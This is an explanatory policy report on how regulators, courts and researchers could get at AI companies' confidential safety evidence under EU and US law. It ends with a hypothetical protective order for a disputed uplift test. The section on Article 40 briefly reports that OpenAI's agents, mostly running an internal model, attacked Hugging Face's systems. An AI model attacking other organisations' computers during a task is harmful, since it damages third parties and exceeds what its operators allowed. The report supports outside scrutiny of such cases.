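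Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe how a request can fail. On the day the application website opened, their team from two Dutch universities applied for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The request included posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 on five of seven grounds. Among other things, the team had not explained well enough why it needed the data, how it would protect them or what it would publish. It also failed to prove that its members qualified as researchers, because the documents it submitted weren't in an official language of the deciding authority. The team had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to apply, but the Irish regulator decided under Irish law.

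Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the result. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame, since they applied before the regulators had published most of their guidance. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start, but small organizations rarely have such people.

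American trade lawyers sign a standard form and usually get an answer within three business days. The European regulators have a harder job, because each request concerns different data and some include private information about millions of people. They could still use standard forms for routine matters such as employment and data security. A Commission official said in May that the process was improving as guidance developed (Brandstätter 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*).

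Researchers have had more success enforcing a separate right to data that anyone can see on a platform, such as public posts. The company decides who qualifies for this access. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X accepted only 4.7 percent of requests. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to public data for research ahead of Hungary's elections. The court confirmed that researchers can sue in their own country.

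The Commission had already fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. In July it accepted X's promises to make access free and stop wrongly excluding people. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) points out that nobody will know how well the changes work until researchers apply. These cases show that Europe will enforce a right of access, but they involved public posts, and a company would fight much harder over an internal safety test.

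### What Article 40 could reach at OpenAI

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on August 31, 2026. Its search feature had 159.1 million users in the EU. Many people use ChatGPT without searching the web, and it is unclear how far the law covers those conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess.

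From January, a university team could ask for OpenAI's tests of how ChatGPT's search responds to teenagers' questions about self-harm. That request would fit the law, which covers children and mental health. A request for tests of whether an unreleased model can break into other companies' computers would probably fail, because such a model isn't part of the search engine. The Hugging Face attack would therefore be hard to investigate this way, since nearly all the agents in it ran on an internal model.

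The DSA has no separate category for AI companies, so a developer whose products don't qualify as a large platform or search engine has no duty under it to give researchers access, however dangerous its models are.

### The AI Act's powerful evaluators

The EU's AI Act has no such gap, but it gives access to the government. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when other information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, according to RGPD's *Article 92*.

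*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, 2026, lets the European Commission demand a model's weights, its source code, the systems that host it and any access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. These powers go beyond METR's access at Anthropic, which excludes the models' architecture.

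The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. It must consider whether they share owners or staff with a company, and whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify them. An automatic ban could exclude groups like METR and Apollo Research, which have gained their experience partly through agreements with AI companies. A professor with no such ties might be more independent but may never have tested an unreleased model.

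These experts work for the Commission and must keep confidential information secret. They can find a flaw that officials would have missed, but the Commission decides what to do about it. A public-interest group can't appoint an expert or demand to see the results.

The regulation contains something very similar to a protective order, but only for a company that the Commission proposes to fine. The company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the Commission's file without redactions, including other companies' secrets, but may not show these documents to their client. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with the client or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it. In exceptional cases, the Commission can still withhold a document or redact part of it.

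The EU has already decided that outsiders can safely read AI companies' secrets when a company needs to defend itself. The same confidentiality terms could bind a critic's lawyer. A business that builds on another company's model can complain to the European Commission and comment before the Commission closes the resulting case, but the regulation gives the business no access to the file.

### The EU code and California's SB 53

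Companies can sign an EU code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskier models, with some exceptions, and to give them "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues' three levels of access build on that term. Signatories also promise that, after release, they will give a suitable number of evaluators free access and won't retaliate against those who publish findings responsibly.

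These promises are useful, especially the last one, but the company selects the evaluators. An evaluator it rejects can complain to the AI Office but has no right to a hearing, and a group that wants to dispute the company's existing tests may not count as an evaluator.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report serious safety incidents to a state office. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among governments that companies should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

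A developer may redact trade secrets from these documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Critics of NorthWestern's power contracts wanted similar descriptions in Montana. But SB 53 gives the public no procedure for challenging a redaction. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation.

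SB 53 does not require an outside audit. California's privacy regulations require some businesses to audit their cybersecurity, but an internal auditor can do the work, and the state receives a certificate of completion rather than the report. Those audits assess how well a business protects personal data, not whether a model can help build a weapon.

### Three proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Another supporter, Representative Houchin, said in a press release from Trahan's office that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

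The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organizations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Companies would have to publish information about their models, report incidents and submit to review by the licensed organizations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

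Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of licensed verification, praised the bill for letting verifiers compete and for allowing the government to revoke their licenses. It also wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix a problem before a catastrophe is imminent. Competition could improve verifiers' methods, but if companies choose and pay their own verifiers, the companies may prefer lenient ones, and the government might not find out until something goes wrong. A regulator could avoid this by assigning verifiers to companies.

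Trahan has since revised the bill. The AI policy publication Transformer compared it with two newer proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the package that the FRONTIER Act came from would have displaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. As of December 4, Congress had not passed any of these bills.

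Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause to other people. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would resemble bank examiners much more than METR's team does. But the MONITOR Act may be more promising for outside critics, because an agency that has to approve a model would make a formal decision on particular evidence, as the FCC does in a merger review. Congress could let outside groups intervene before that decision and read the evidence under a protective order. Government evaluators who work continuously inside a company might prevent more harm, but there may be no single decision for outsiders to contest.

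### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

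The auditors' reports go to the board committee (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). That could help directors who suspect managers are hiding a problem, but the accord doesn't promise the public a copy. It also doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. The signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

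| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who examines confidential evidence | Who selects them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSA Article 40 | In force; covers ChatGPT from January 2027 | Vetted researchers | A national regulator, from those who apply |
| AI Act | In force | The AI Office and appointed experts | The Commission |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Outside evaluators | The company |
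| SB 53 | In force | Nobody outside government has a right to | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Licensed verifiers | The government licenses them |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | The new regulator | The government |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators | The government |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside auditors | Not settled |

### An illustration: a disputed safety test

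In a hypothetical dispute, a company releases a model and announces that its tests show the model is safe. In one test, people with no scientific training tried to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. The company reports that 31 percent of those using the model succeeded, compared with 28 percent of those using only the internet, and that the difference was not statistically significant. It doesn't publish the number of participants.

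A public-interest group suspects that the test was too small. If each test group had 1,000 people, the model probably raises the success rate by no more than about 7 percentage points. If each had 50, the same percentages would be compatible with an increase of 21 points. The company's statement would be accurate in both cases, but poor evidence of safety in the second.

The group asks to see the records. A protective order might set these terms:

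1. Eligibility: The group may nominate six lawyers and technical experts, including its own staff. Each applies individually, discloses funding and investments, and swears that they take no part in an AI company's competitive decision-making. The company has three business days to object.
2. Material: The company lists every test it ran on this risk, including abandoned ones. The readers choose which records to see, such as the test plan, number of participants, scoring rules, individual scores and staff messages about the test's quality. They can rerun the calculations on an isolated computer with their own software. The model's weights and architecture stay with the company.
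3. Later employment: For a year, readers may not help an AI company develop or test models in the area they examined. For three years, they report any job with an AI company to the judge.
4. Hazardous details: Only two readers, with suitable expertise and security checks, may see the laboratory tasks and the model's answers. They can tell the others whether the tasks were realistic but not how to perform them. Any reader who finds an immediate danger may alert a designated government agency at once.
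5. Sanctions: The judge may fine someone who breaks the order up to $250,000, bar them from future cases or refer them for prosecution. Penalties are lower for accidents that people report promptly. If the company withholds a record, the judge may assume that it would have hurt the company's case.
6. Public version: Both sides publish their arguments with confidential passages removed. The company must justify each cut, and may not remove a conclusion just because it is unfavorable. The judge rules on disputed cuts and publishes a decision that explains how much the missing evidence matters.
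7. Appeal: Either side has ten business days to appeal a ruling on access or redactions. The disputed passage stays secret in the meantime, but the rest of the case continues.

Most of these terms come from arrangements that already work elsewhere. The FCC lets nonprofits use their own lawyers and experts, and the fine matches the one in the Sysco case. The list of tests is more ambitious. With it, the group would not have to prove that it needs a document it has never heard of, and it could see whether the company ran five tests and published only the most flattering one. If the company abandoned a test because it was a bad test, it could show the readers why.

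The employment rule would be the hardest on experts. Few people understand these tests, and many who do move between AI companies and nonprofits. A complete ban on working for AI companies would deter most of them, so the one-year limit covers only work where a reader could use the confidential information. The Federal Circuit took the same approach in the Deutsche Bank case.

Hazardous details would remain a problem even if every reader were honest. If the two specialists disagreed about whether the tasks were realistic, their colleagues could not settle the argument, and the judge probably couldn't either. A neutral expert, like the one Judge Nichols suggested in the steel case, could examine the tasks and advise the judge. The number of participants is a much easier question, because the company could reveal it without helping anyone build a weapon.

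### Who would issue the order?

No current law clearly gives the group a place to request this order. The United States has no general requirement that an agency approve a model before release, so there is usually no proceeding in which to intervene. The group could alert California's attorney general to a false statement, but SB 53 doesn't make it a party to any case the state brings. The group could get discovery through a lawsuit only if it had its own legal claim, and doubts about a company's statistics aren't enough to give it one.

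If the MONITOR Act passed, the Commerce Department's new regulator could hear the dispute when deciding whether to approve the model. American law already lets interested people appear before agencies when this won't disrupt the agency's work, but appearing doesn't entitle them to read confidential files. Congress would therefore also need to provide for protective orders, as it did for anti-dumping cases. It would have to let the regulator punish breaches with penalties comparable to the long bans the ITC can impose, and it would have to send appeals to a court.

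In Europe, the Commission could investigate the company's claim and already has the technical access it needs. But it would need new rules to admit the group, since only a company facing a fine can use the Commission's disclosure terms. EU courts could then hear appeals. If the product were ChatGPT's search, the group could instead find a university partner and apply under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. It would have to present its complaint as research into a systemic risk, and the digital services coordinator would decide whether to grant access, not whether the test showed that the model was safe.

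A company could also agree to most of these terms by contract and name a retired judge as arbitrator. The arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. Under METR's agreement with Anthropic, METR's only recourse in such disputes is to complain publicly. But an arbitrator can't jail anyone for contempt, and the contract would bind only companies willing to sign it.
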